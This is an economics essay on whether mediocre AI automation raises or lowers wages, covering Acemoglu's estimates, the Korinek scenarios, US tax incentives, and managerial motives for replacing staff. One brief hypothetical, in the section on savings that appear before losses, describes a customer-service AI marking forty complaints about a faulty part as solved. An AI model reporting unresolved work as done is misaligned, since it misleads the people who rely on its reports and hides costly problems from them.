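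The argument applies to technologies that replace workers as well as those that help them. With many goods and many kinds of workers, the average wage still rises as long as investment goods, such as machines and buildings, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Caselli and Manning say most data support this condition. Even where the condition doesn't hold, at least one kind of worker must gain.

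Acemoglu and Restrepo don't dispute the result. Restrepo traces the idea to the economist Herbert Simon in 1965. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, where firms can get as much capital as they want at a constant price, the average wage rises in proportion to TFP. In the example, a 10% saving on 3 points of tasks equals 0.3% of output. Workers receive 60% of output, so if the whole gain goes to them, the average wage rises by about 0.5%. With a 90% saving, it would rise by about 12%.

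The objection therefore refutes one version of the worry about so-so technology, that being so-so is enough to make the average worker permanently poorer. But the gain is only 0.5%, so fairly modest departures from Caselli and Manning's assumptions can wipe it out.

### When losses remain

In the example, the average wage ends up 0.5% higher only once the economy has about 13% more capital, which takes time to build. If extra investment added 1% to the capital stock each year, wages would stay below their old level for more than a decade, and further automation could push them down again before they recovered. Caselli and Manning compare economies that have finished adjusting and deliberately leave out the transition. For a worker who is 55 when the machine arrives, wages during the transition may matter more than where they end up.

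The interest rate may not return to its old level either. In Caselli and Manning's formula, a rise in the rate reduces workers' income in proportion to the whole capital stock, including old machines. If that stock is worth three years of output, a rise of 0.1 percentage points costs workers 0.3% of output, cancelling the entire gain from the 10% saving. Cancelling the gain from the 90% saving would take a rise of about 2.3 percentage points.

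Caselli and Manning see no particular reason why a new technology should raise the interest rate in the long run. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo argue in *Uneven Growth* (2022) that automation raises the returns to wealth, which can leave wages stagnant. The two groups disagree about how readily people provide more capital. If people will provide it only for a higher return, part of the gain from the technology goes to them.

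Caselli and Manning allow for two other ways workers could miss out. The machines may need something that investment can't easily supply, such as a rare earth, whose owners would then collect the gain. Or the technology may weaken competition, so that firms can raise prices further above their costs. Both are plausible for AI, at least for a while, because the systems need scarce chips and electricity and a handful of companies sell the best models.

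Some workers can also lose a lot even when the average wage rises. Suppose clerical workers, who can't do any other job, earned 12% of national income and did all the automated tasks, which accounted for 3 points of that. Their share falls to 9%. Once capital has adjusted, total output is almost 6% higher, mostly because of the additional machines. Other workers each earn almost 6% more, clerical workers earn about a fifth less, and the average wage is up by 0.5%. For the clerical workers to be no worse off, the machine would have to cut the cost of the automated tasks by about 99%.

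Caselli and Manning note that a government could tax the winners to compensate the losers, because the average has risen, but that this may be politically difficult. In the clerical example, full compensation would take almost nine-tenths of what the other workers had gained.

If clerical workers can easily move into other jobs, however, other workers share the loss of tasks, all wages move together, and everyone ends up about 0.5% better off. Restrepo concludes that automation lowers an exposed group's real wages only when its members can't easily move *and* the cost saving is small. The saving is small in the mid-quality scenario, so whether AI permanently hurts particular workers there depends largely on how easily they can change jobs.

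Caselli and Manning are fairly optimistic about this. They observe that employment in different occupations has changed enormously over time while relative wages have changed much less, as you would expect if people choose careers partly by what they pay. But that argument works best for people at the start of their careers, who can still avoid training for an occupation such as bookkeeping. Someone who is already a bookkeeper at 50 has to start again in a different occupation.

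Evidence on groups of people is less encouraging than evidence on occupations. Acemoglu and colleagues divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the country, and followed the groups' pay from 1980 to 2016. A group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation saw its wages fall by 12% relative to other groups, while a group with 10% more new tasks saw a relative rise of 8.5%. Together, automation and new tasks accounted for between 67% and 84% of the differences in wage growth between groups. If people could move freely into equally good work, the groups that lost tasks shouldn't have been so far behind after 36 years.

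Because these are comparisons between groups, they can't show whether automation raised or lowered wages overall. Restrepo cites a separate estimate, from earlier work with Acemoglu, that automation has raised the general level of US wages by about 6% since 1980. This is consistent with Caselli and Manning on average wages, but it is a small gain over such a long period, given that a group that lost a tenth of its tasks fell 12% behind.

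The groups that lost 10% of their tasks also worked 8.2% fewer hours per person, relative to the others. Caselli and Manning's main model can't produce this kind of loss in hours, because it assumes that everyone will work for any wage above zero.

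## How large would the economic gains and the job losses be?

The economic gain from AI depends mainly on how much work firms give it and how much cheaper it does that work. Economists broadly agree on how to combine these two quantities but not on how large they are, so their estimates of the rise in total factor productivity (TFP) range from less than 1% over a decade to more than 13% by 2030.

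### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first appeared in 2024. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, by which TFP rises by roughly the affected tasks' share of GDP times the saving on them. With Acemoglu's inputs,

TFP gain = 20% × 23% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years.

The 20% is the share of GDP that comes from tasks exposed to AI. Acemoglu took it from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. The 23% is the share of exposed tasks that firms could automate at a profit. It comes from a 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, so it reflects the cost of image-recognition systems rather than chatbots.

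The 14.4% saving is the product of two figures in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. In early experiments, AI tools saved an average of 27% of labour costs. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of exposed work, so a 27% saving on labour cuts the total cost of that work by 14.4%.

Those experiments mostly covered tasks that are easy to learn. Acemoglu expects smaller savings on hard-to-learn tasks, where the right decision depends on context and no objective measure shows whether it was right. Allowing for these smaller savings lowers the estimate by about a fifth, to 0.53%.

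Both figures are very small. A gain of 0.66% over ten years is about 0.07 percentage points a year, while TFP normally grows by about 1% a year. The estimate is also inconsistent with mass displacement, because it covers only 4.6% of the work (20% × 23%).

All of these inputs predate 2025, but in June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55%, and he told Lichtenberg that GDP might rise by 1% or 1.5%. GDP can rise by more than TFP because firms also add capital. He said that really large productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he doubted was near.

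Daron Acemoglu expects AI to be able to take over less than 5% of work completely in the next ten years, according to Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), a Chinese translation of an essay he wrote in July. One of his examples is the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was already 95% accurate in 1997. Consumers still got almost nothing out of the technology for two decades, because of a corporate takeover, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems.

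In an October post reprinted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu calls AI "potentially very important and transformative". That month, he was also among the economists warning that unemployment could triple within a decade on the current course, according to *CBS News Says AI's Pace of Change Outstrips Anything in Modern Memory* (2026). This warning is hard to reconcile with his estimate that firms will automate 4.6% of work. If unemployment tripled from about 4%, another 8% of the labour force would be out of work, which would require firms to automate far more than he estimates.

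### What the critics would change

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula in 2024 and got a gain ten times as large, 6.8% over ten years. They assumed that 60% of GDP is exposed, that half of the exposed tasks are profitable to automate, that labour savings average 40%, and that labour makes up 57% of costs. The largest part of the difference comes from exposure, where their figure is three times Acemoglu's.

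Models have improved since Eloundou and colleagues made their ratings, when GPT-4 was new, and that is a good reason to raise the exposure figure. The MIT study of office work rated 63% of catalogued tasks as ones where AI could save time. This offers only limited support for Aghion and Bunel, because the study used a time-saving threshold of 10% instead of 50% and didn't weight tasks by their share of GDP.

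Falling prices are a reason to raise the estimated share of tasks that are profitable to automate. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated an annual fall of 5-fold to 10-fold. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated about 13-fold.

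The prices firms actually pay have fallen more slowly. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, on what American businesses pay per million tokens, the word fragments AI companies bill for. The price fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September, a 41% drop, or a little less than 3-fold at an annual rate. Part of the drop came from businesses switching to cheaper models, since the share of usage going to the most advanced models was falling. The price per token also leaves out how many tokens a task needs, which can rise when firms move from chatbots to agents.

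Even free AI would not change Acemoglu's result much if it could do only what his inputs assume. If every exposed task became profitable to automate, the gain would be 20% × 100% × 14.4%, or 2.9% over ten years. The cost saving stays at 14.4% because AI saved workers only some of their time in the experiments. If free AI did the exposed tasks without workers, firms would save the whole labour cost, and the gain would be nearly 11%. A low estimate therefore depends more on AI still needing workers to do part of each task than on AI staying expensive.

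Acemoglu also left new tasks out of the calculation. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes his reasons, which include that new tasks are hard to measure and that the industry isn't concentrating on them. He adds that some may be harmful, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online. The post argues that this is too gloomy, since many people use AI to make pictures and songs for enjoyment. The omission matters for workers as well as for output, because new tasks raise the demand for labour.

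Another objection is that the estimate leaves out gains from scientific advances. Acemoglu didn't expect AI to produce large ones within ten years, but that assumption looks less safe after AI's work in mathematics in 2026 than it did in 2024. A newer model estimates whether faster research would raise output much by 2030, which is a separate question.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, calculate what different assumptions about AI imply for the American economy at the start of 2030. They published the paper in September through the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic benefits when customers and investors expect AI to matter a great deal, and it has a reason to make the job losses look manageable. It also supplied the records of Claude use that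 set the paper's starting value for how much work AI can affect. But the paper gives its equations and inputs in full, so anyone can change the assumptions. It attaches no probabilities to its scenarios.

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62.4% of workers, and AI directly affects only their tasks. It affects all other workers, from electricians to cleaners, indirectly. When firms need fewer cognitive workers, pay in that group falls only slowly, so some people lose their jobs and look for work, often in the other group.

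| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Labour tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which firms use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain where they use it, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Equivalent cut in cost | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
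| **Results, compared with no AI** | | | |
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| **Change since mid-2026** | | | |
| Cognitive jobs | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |

In the modest scenario, firms use AI for 20% × 20% = 4% of all the work people did before. AI replaces the worker in half of those cases, so machines take over 2% of labour tasks. New tasks make up for half of that. The gain in TFP is close to Acemoglu's estimate but arrives in about six years instead of ten. GDP is 1.6% higher as a result, equal to about ten months of ordinary growth.

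In the model, cognitive employment falls by 0.5% in total from mid-2026 to 2030. In normal times, 0.63% of cognitive workers leave their jobs each month, so firms could achieve the whole decline by not replacing the people who leave in a single month, and hardly anyone would need to lose a job.

Research adds very little in any scenario. AI increases the research budget only by making the economy richer, and new ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. If GDP is 5% higher, annual TFP growth from new ideas rises from 1.00% to at most 1.05%. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, because they leave out AI research that produces better AI and so automates more work. Still, over a period this short, their result is a fair answer to the objection about science, because experiments and product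 development remain slow.

Unemployment triples in the extreme scenario, but GDP is also almost a third larger, which provides enough new income to compensate the people who lose out. The modest scenario has the small gains of mid-quality AI without its job losses. In both scenarios, displaced workers who find a job in the other group immediately earn the full wage there despite their inexperience, so the results understate the harm to individuals in that respect.

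### Small gains with wide use

In these scenarios, firms use AI more when it saves them more. But they would use mid-quality AI widely, and mostly to replace people, even though it saved them little.

Korinek and colleagues mention this possibility and link it to Acemoglu and Restrepo's so-so technologies. In their example, GDP rises by 7.2% but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain. But the AI in this example is far better than so-so, since it cuts costs by 36%, as in the substantial scenario. Workers lose because no new tasks appear and capital is scarce.

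Their equations also work for a smaller saving. To a first approximation,

TFP gain = 0.6 × tasks affected × use × gain per task

tasks automated = tasks affected × use × share that replaces workers,

where 0.6 is the labour share. For the modest scenario this gives

TFP gain = 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.72%

tasks automated = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2%.

Now suppose that AI affects and performs as much work as in the substantial scenario, replaces workers as often as in the extreme one, and has a gain of only 0.1, which means that it is about 10% cheaper than people. Then

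TFP gain = 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.72%

tasks automated = 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 10.8%.

Machines take over more than five times as much work for the same gain in productivity. None of the paper's scenarios has a gain as low as 0.1, but when Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults, a quarter of those who answered the relevant question gave answers that imply a gain of 0.09 or less.

The effect on wages depends on how much capital becomes available. Automation increases the demand for machines, which raises the price of using them. In the model, a 1% rise in that price brings forth 3% more capital. If half as many new tasks appear as machines take over, as in the modest scenario, then

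change in the price of capital = [0.012 + (0.5 − 0.05) × 0.108 / 0.4] / (3 + 0.5 / 0.6) = 3.5%

change in the average wage = 1.2% − (0.4 / 0.6) × 3.5% = −1.1%.

The average wage would rise by 0.012, or 1.2%, if the price of capital stayed the same. The share of tasks automated is 0.108, and capital's share of income is 0.4. The same approximation gives the other results below.

| By 2030, compared with no AI | Modest scenario | Wide use, small gain |
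|---|---|---|
| Labour tasks automated | 2% | 10.8% |
| TFP | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| Capital stock | +2.3% | +10% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +4.9% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | −1.1% |
| Cognitive jobs | −0.8% | −3.3% |

(The modest scenario's −0.8% is the full adjustment since 2024, while the paper's −0.5% starts in mid-2026 and allows for delays. The paper's exact equations give slightly larger losses for the case of wide use and small gain, with wages down 1.4% and cognitive jobs down 3.5%.)

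Of the 4.9% rise in GDP, which may seem too large for mid-quality AI, only 0.7 points come from getting more out of the same people and machines. The other 4.2 come from having more machines, which somebody has to pay for. In the model the capital stock is worth 3.5 years of GDP, so adding 10% to it costs over a third of a year's GDP. Replacing the added capital as it wears out then takes about 1.8% of GDP every year, or more if it is computer chips that soon become obsolete. Living standards would therefore rise much less than GDP, and people who live on their wages would be slightly poorer.

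Job losses are much smaller than the share of tasks automated. Of every 100 tasks people used to do, 62.4 were cognitive. Machines take over 10.8 of these and 5.4 new ones appear, which leaves 57 cognitive tasks out of 94.6. If the same number of workers spread evenly over all the tasks that people now do, the cognitive share of employment falls from 62.4% to 60.3%. About 2 in every 100 workers, or roughly 3 million people in the United States, have to move to non-cognitive work.

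That is four times as many as in the modest scenario, but it isn't mass unemployment. By the same calculation, cognitive jobs fall by 4.5% in the substantial scenario, and unemployment reaches only 4.6%. With a loss of 3.3%, unemployment would probably stay below 4.6%, unless displaced workers found it harder to get new jobs.

### Why the job losses have a limit

In the model, automation that saves firms little money tends to stop itself from displacing more people. As machines take over tasks, capital gets 3.5% more expensive and labour gets 1.1% cheaper, which uses up almost half of AI's 10% cost advantage. If no new tasks appeared, the advantage would vanish before firms had automated all 10.8% of tasks, and they would save money by giving some of the work back to people.

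In the extreme scenario, machines take over 27% of labour tasks. Under the paper's exact equations, with wages free to adjust and no new tasks, firms would automate that much only if AI were nearly a quarter cheaper than people at pre-AI prices. TFP would then rise by more than 4%. So AI that is barely cheaper than people can cause substantial displacement, but not the largest job losses.

This limit works only if wages fall and managers respond to costs. If wages don't fall, workers never become cheap enough to get tasks back. And a manager who buys AI for reasons other than cost may not give the work back to people when the saving disappears.

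The saving also probably wouldn't stay near 10%. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.3 for their modest scenario because field trials and leading firms had reported gains of about that size, though most of the trials studied workers using AI rather than AI replacing them. Falling prices would raise the saving further. A system that costs 90% as much as the workers it replaces would cost 53% as much if its whole price fell by 41%, as the price of tokens did between March and September 2026. AI would remain only slightly cheaper than people if most of its cost came from things that don't get cheaper as quickly, such as checking its answers, fixing its mistakes and connecting it to the company's other software.

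Firms would also have to use AI far more than they do now. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, and even those used it for few tasks. Korinek and colleagues' starting values for mid-2026, 14% of tasks affected and 10% use, imply that AI did about 1.4% of the work. That share would have to grow more than eightfold to reach the 12% assumed here by 2030. Firms would have to make this change for a saving that starts at 10% and shrinks to about 5% as capital gets more expensive and labour gets cheaper.

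## Why would a firm replace staff with a system that works no better?

A company can gain by replacing staff with a machine that does no better work and uses just as many resources, if the government, the dismissed workers or the customers bear part of the cost. Managers may also gain from the replacement when the company does not. These gains may help explain the decision, since a saving of 5% or 10% alone hardly seems worth reorganising a department for.

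### Taxes on workers and machines

In the United States, taxes add more to the cost of a worker than to the cost of a machine. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated an effective tax rate on labour of 25.5%. This rate combines all the taxes that separate what an employer pays from what the job is worth to the worker, and it rises to 33.5% if the welfare payments people lose when they work are included. The rate on equipment and software, which measures how much of an investment's return goes in tax, fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

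About half of the fall before 2017 came from more generous depreciation rules. Normally, a company deducts a machine's cost from its taxable profit gradually over the machine's life. Under full expensing, it deducts the whole cost in the first year. With a 21% corporate tax, buying a $100 machine then cuts the company's tax bill by $21, and the government later takes 21% of what the machine earns. In effect, the government has paid for a 21% stake, so the company earns the same percentage return on its own $79 as it would without the tax. Shareholders still owe tax on their dividends. But if the company borrows to buy the machine, it can also deduct the interest, and the overall rate falls below zero.

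Full expensing was being phased out until Congress made it permanent in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025. Under the old law, companies could write off only 40% of the cost immediately in 2025, and none of it immediately from 2027. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), the act cut the effective rate on corporate equipment from 10.8% to 3.3%, and the rate on ready-made software from 20.2% to 1.8%. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) applies the argument to AI, using the older figures of 25.5% and 5%.

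Suppose the customer-service company pays $40,000 a year for an agent, who takes home $29,800 after tax and would work for that amount. An AI system that can replace the agent costs $100,000. It loses a quarter of its value every year and its investors want a 5% return, so it costs $30,000 a year before tax. Without taxes, the agent would be $200 a year cheaper. Taxes raise both costs, because the company has to cover the agent's $10,200 in taxes and the system has to earn enough to leave its investors $5,000 after tax.

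| Effective tax rates | Yearly cost of the agent | Yearly cost of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| No taxes | $29,800 | $30,000 |
| 25.5% on labour, 20.2% on software (before the 2025 act) | $40,000 | $31,270 |
| 25.5% on labour, 1.8% on software (since the 2025 act) | $40,000 | $30,090 |
| 25.5% on both | $40,000 | $31,710 |
| 18.2% on labour, 26.7% on software | $36,440 | $31,820 |

Under current law the system is almost $10,000 a year cheaper than the agent, although it uses slightly more resources. Most of this advantage comes from the taxes on the agent's pay, and only about $1,200 comes from the 2025 act.

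A company that rents AI by the token gets the tax advantage indirectly. It deducts the fee from its profit just as it deducts wages, but the supplier can write off its chips at once, so it may charge less. The advantage is probably smaller than in the example, because part of the fee pays the supplier's engineers, who owe tax like any other workers.

The tax code favours machines over workers however good the machines are. This changes the company's decision only when the machine and the worker cost similar amounts before tax, as they would with mid-quality AI. If a system cost $3,000 a year, the company would replace the agent with it under any tax code.

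The agent's taxes also pay for public services. If the agent soon finds another job at the same pay, the government collects the same tax there and the company's choice does no harm. The Tax Foundation similarly argues in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* that critics of self-checkout overlook the other productive work cashiers can do. The harm comes when displaced people stay out of work or end up in worse jobs.

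### What equal tax treatment would cost

Taxing workers and machines at the same rate still leaves the AI system in the example more than $8,000 cheaper than the agent. The tax on capital applies only to the $5,000 return, not to the $25,000 of value that the system loses each year, while the tax on labour applies to all of the agent's pay. Fuller equal treatment therefore requires lower taxes on labour.

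Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be 18.2% on labour and 26.7% on equipment and software. Employment would be 4% higher than under the tax system of the 2010s, for the same government revenue. The AI system in the example would still be $4,600 cheaper than the agent under these taxes. In their model the company should then use it, because market prices at the best tax rates reflect what workers and machines are worth to society.

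This would be a very large reform. The model assumes that labour earns 56% of national income, so cutting the tax on labour by 7.3 percentage points would give up revenue worth about 4% of national income a year, which the tax on capital would have to replace. Ending full expensing would raise only a small part of that. Brosy (2025), in *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*, reports an official estimate that restoring it for equipment costs $363 billion over ten years, or roughly 0.1% of GDP a year. Repeal would also slow growth a little. The Tax Policy Center, where Brosy works, expects permanent expensing of equipment and research, together with looser limits on deducting interest, to raise GDP by 0.3% in 2035.

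The high recommended tax on capital depends on Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that savers supply 0.65% more capital when the after-tax return rises by 1%. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick called this nonstandard and cited estimates of 6% to 14%. If capital responds that strongly, a 26.7% tax would drive much of it away, and the best rate would be far lower. Acemoglu and colleagues still found a bias against labour when they assumed a response of 1%.

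There is also little sign that tax breaks for machines have reduced total employment. One study compared American counties that benefited a lot from faster write-offs with counties that benefited less, and found that investment in the first group rose by 3.3% and employment by 2%. Another study found that firms that bought more equipment because of such tax breaks employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Even in Acemoglu and colleagues' own model, the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by 1%. They object that this was a poor use of the money, because each extra job cost about $163,000 in lost revenue. An equally costly cut in labour taxes would have created jobs for about $46,000 each.

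If a government can't change the main tax rates, Acemoglu and colleagues propose a tax on automation alone, set so that firms automate a task only if the machine saves more than about 10%. The customer-service system from the first section saved 6% of the pay it replaced, so the company wouldn't buy it under this tax. The tax would raise employment by 1.1% and reduce output by only 0.1%, because it would stop only automation that saves little.

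Such a tax would be very hard to run. Lawrence Katz, another economist who commented on the paper, doubted that a tax office could tell which software replaces workers and which helps them. Self-driving lorries might look like so-so technology at first but later make transport so cheap that new markets and jobs appear. Katz also cited French evidence that automation increased employment in industries facing foreign competition. Zwick expected the tax to create a lot of work for accountants, since an industry already helps companies relabel parts of buildings as equipment, which they can write off faster.

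Politicians and campaigners have been proposing simpler taxes. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, reports that Gates wants to tax both robots and AI tokens. A bill described by Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, would spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure and care. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists both robot and token taxes alongside equal treatment of labour and capital. A token tax would be easier to collect than an automation tax, but it would hit an AI system that helps an agent just as hard as one that replaces the agent. The MIT economist Iván Werning, who has studied how heavily governments should tax robots, thinks that supporters of a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off", according to MIT Economics' *Should we tax robots?*

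### Pay that workers couldn't get elsewhere

Even without taxes, a worker can cost the company more than the worker could earn in another job. Economists call the difference a rent. Companies may pay rents to discourage quitting or slacking, or because a union has bargained for them or licensing rules limit who can do the job. Extra pay for danger or a scarce skill isn't a rent.

Suppose that the 40 dismissed agents, who earned $40,000 each, can get only about $29,600 elsewhere. The company saves $100,000 a year, but the agents together lose about $415,000, so the company and the agents combined are $315,000 worse off. (This leaves out the sales that other firms lose when the agents spend less.)

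Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, show that companies have the strongest reason to automate exactly these jobs. If a machine could do two jobs equally well, replacing the one with the higher pay saves more. Ignoring knock-on effects on other workers, the effect of automating a small part of the work done by one group is

change in TFP = (group's share of income) × (share of its work automated) × [m × s − (m − 1)].

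Here s is still the machine's cost saving, and m is pay in the automated jobs divided by what the same workers could earn elsewhere. If there are no rents, m is 1 and any saving raises productivity. If the automated jobs pay 35% more than the alternatives, m is 1.35 and the machine must save about 26% before productivity rises. In that case, a so-so technology that saves 6% would make the economy slightly poorer.

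The 35% is Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for jobs that Americans lost to automation between 1980 and 2016. They reasoned that if automation destroys jobs with high rents, pay in an affected group should fall most for people somewhat below the top, because the lowest earners have no rent to lose and some of the best-paid jobs are impossible to automate. The data fit this pattern, with the largest losses between the 70th and 95th percentiles of each group. Affected groups also moved out of jobs that few people quit, and out of industries and occupations that paid more than others for similar workers.

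Over those 36 years, automation reduced costs by enough to raise TFP by 3%, but the loss of well-paid jobs cancelled 60% to 90% of the gain, leaving a net increase of between 0.3% and 1.3%. These figures mostly reflect older machinery and software, and they depend on how much of the extra pay was a rent. If some of it rewarded skills that don't appear in the data, the losses were smaller.

The argument also assumes that workers can't keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. The AI system costs the company $37,500 for each agent it replaces. If an agent could earn only $29,600 elsewhere, the agent and the company would both be better off if the agent stayed for $37,000. Employers are often reluctant to cut pay because they worry about morale and about losing their best people. But where the two sides can agree on a pay cut, the company no longer has this reason to automate.

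Rents (pay above what workers could get elsewhere) give a company a reason to buy excellent AI too, but excellent AI saves enough to make up for the workers' loss. The motive is probably weak in call centres with low pay and high turnover. It should be stronger in banks or law firms where junior staff earn large rents.

### Work moved to the customer

A shopper who scans groceries does the cashier's job without pay, so the shop records the same sales with fewer paid hours. In *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it*, Brown quotes Acemoglu's observation that kiosks were slower than cashiers and often got stuck. Acemoglu lists shifting work to customers as one of the main reasons companies buy so-so technology. His other example is automated phone menus, which make callers press the right sequence of numbers before they reach a person who can help.

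Customers can easily lose more than the company saves. If each of the 400,000 enquiries the AI system answers takes the caller three minutes longer than before, customers lose 20,000 hours a year. At $15 an hour, that time is worth $300,000, three times what the company saves. Official productivity figures leave out customers' unpaid time, so the department would appear to have become more productive.

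Self-checkout also makes theft and honest mistakes easier. In 2016 Adrian Beck and Matt Hopkins, criminologists at the University of Leicester, reported on about a million shopping trips in which customers scanned their own goods. About 4% of the goods by value went unscanned. Supermarket profit margins are often smaller than that, so many stores add attendants, cameras and exit gates, which offset part of the saving on cashiers. In 2024 the discount chain Dollar General removed self-checkout from about 12,000 of its American stores, largely because of such losses.

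Shops notice missing goods, but wasting customers' time doesn't reduce their profits unless the customers leave. If each of the 20,000 customers left without a usable answer brings in $200 of profit a year, the company loses its whole saving when 500 of them, or 2.5%, go elsewhere. That gives it a strong reason not to annoy them, but people rarely know how good a help line is before they need it, and leaving achieves nothing if every rival has the same phone menu. Acemoglu points to American airlines, which face little competition and keep investing in automated service that customers dislike.

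Some customers benefit when a company moves work to them. A person buying one sandwich may prefer a kiosk to a queue, and others accept worse service for a lower price. The exchange can be fair if the company passes on its savings.

This motive depends on the technology being mediocre. An AI system that solved a billing problem in ten seconds would save callers time. Acemoglu expects self-checkout to become efficient once a kiosk can read everything in a trolley without scanning.

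### Savings that appear before the losses

Payroll falls in the first month after a layoff, while the cost of worse work may take a year to appear and may fall on another department's budget. For example, a customer service AI could politely answer forty complaints about the same faulty part and record each one as solved. The company would find out about the part only when customers returned thousands of products, and by then nobody would connect the cost of the returns with the savings in customer service.

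The company's books also leave out what the agents knew. The Congressional Research Service treats the skills that workers build up within one firm as an investment, like software, but notes that they are harder to measure. A company can dismiss the only person who understands its oldest billing system and report a saving, whereas it would have to report a loss if it scrapped a $100,000 machine.

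Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 that if a job has two parts and the employer can measure only one, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the other. A department head with a target for cost per enquiry will therefore tend to undervalue good judgement and know-how.

Mid-quality AI makes this mistake especially likely because its work is uneven. A firm would reject an obviously bad system after its first trial, and an excellent one would have few faults to miss. If 60% of answers are usable, as in the MIT study of office tasks, a manager who checked three would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing no failures. Even a few more checks could miss the rare mistakes that cost the most.

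The company pays severance up front. Four weeks' pay comes to about $3,100 per agent, more than the $2,500 a year it saves by dismissing one. If it has to rehire ten of the 40 after a year, and recruiting and training cost $10,000 each, it loses another full year's savings. With savings this small, a careful manager would let posts lapse as people quit rather than lay anyone off. This is one reason to expect mid-quality AI to reduce hiring more than it increases layoffs. Severance deters layoffs less if the company reports it as a one-off restructuring charge and directs investors to a profit figure that excludes it.

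### Managers who need results

Even a manager who sees all these costs may have personal reasons to go ahead. In Brown's article, Acemoglu complains that executives' pay depends on the share price. Executives paid this way can benefit from what investors currently believe about AI, and one who leaves in three years may never deal with the consequences.

Money already committed to AI adds to the pressure to replace staff. Suppose the company has signed a two-year contract for a system that costs $1.8 million a year and can replace agents who cost $1.6 million a year. Signing was a mistake, since the company loses $200,000 a year even if the system replaces everyone it can. But the company now owes the $1.8 million a year whether or not it keeps the agents. If it keeps them and the system adds nothing, it loses the whole amount, so dismissing them is cheaper. The dismissals also give the manager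 who signed the contract $1.6 million in annual savings to show the board.

The manager could instead try to use AI to sell more. According to Brown, some German manufacturers looked for other work for their skilled staff when they installed robots. But expansion is hardest when AI is mediocre. The original $1.5 million system lowered the department's costs by just 2%, and even if the company passed on the whole saving in lower prices, it would gain few customers. Better tools for agents might raise sales more, but Acemoglu thinks the big technology companies have given them low priority. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024), he argues that the industry concentrates on imitating whole people. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026) summarises his later warning that current incentives push AI towards automation by default.

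Imitation can be rational too. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in 1990 that managers who care about their reputations may follow the crowd even when they have information that suggests they shouldn't. People blame a manager's judgement if the manager fails alone, but blame bad luck if every company in the industry fails in the same way. Surveys of executives are unlikely to reveal how common this is, since few would give copying a rival as their reason.

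Other firms automate because they believe the hype. Acemoglu's example is Tesla, which tried to fully automate its California assembly plant. This caused delays and malfunctions, and Elon Musk later admitted it was a mistake. Imitation and hype can lead firms to automate whether AI is good, mediocre or doesn't work at all.

A company may also know that AI is mediocre now but expect later models to be better, which is plausible given how quickly AI has improved. Suppose that the $1.8 million system came without a long contract and its price fell by a quarter after a year, to $1.35 million. Replacing the agents now would lose $200,000 in the first year and save $250,000 in the second. A company that waited a year before replacing its agents would save the same $250,000 without the loss. It could also keep them longer if the better model was late or disappointing, whereas a company that had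 already dismissed its agents would have to hire and train new ones.

Buying early therefore makes sense only if the company gains something in the first year that it couldn't buy later. Acemoglu says that some companies hope to collect data and learn by doing, and so be ahead of their rivals in ten years. But a company could learn much of this by running the system on a tenth of its enquiries while keeping its agents.

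## Can competition make firms cut more jobs than is good for them?

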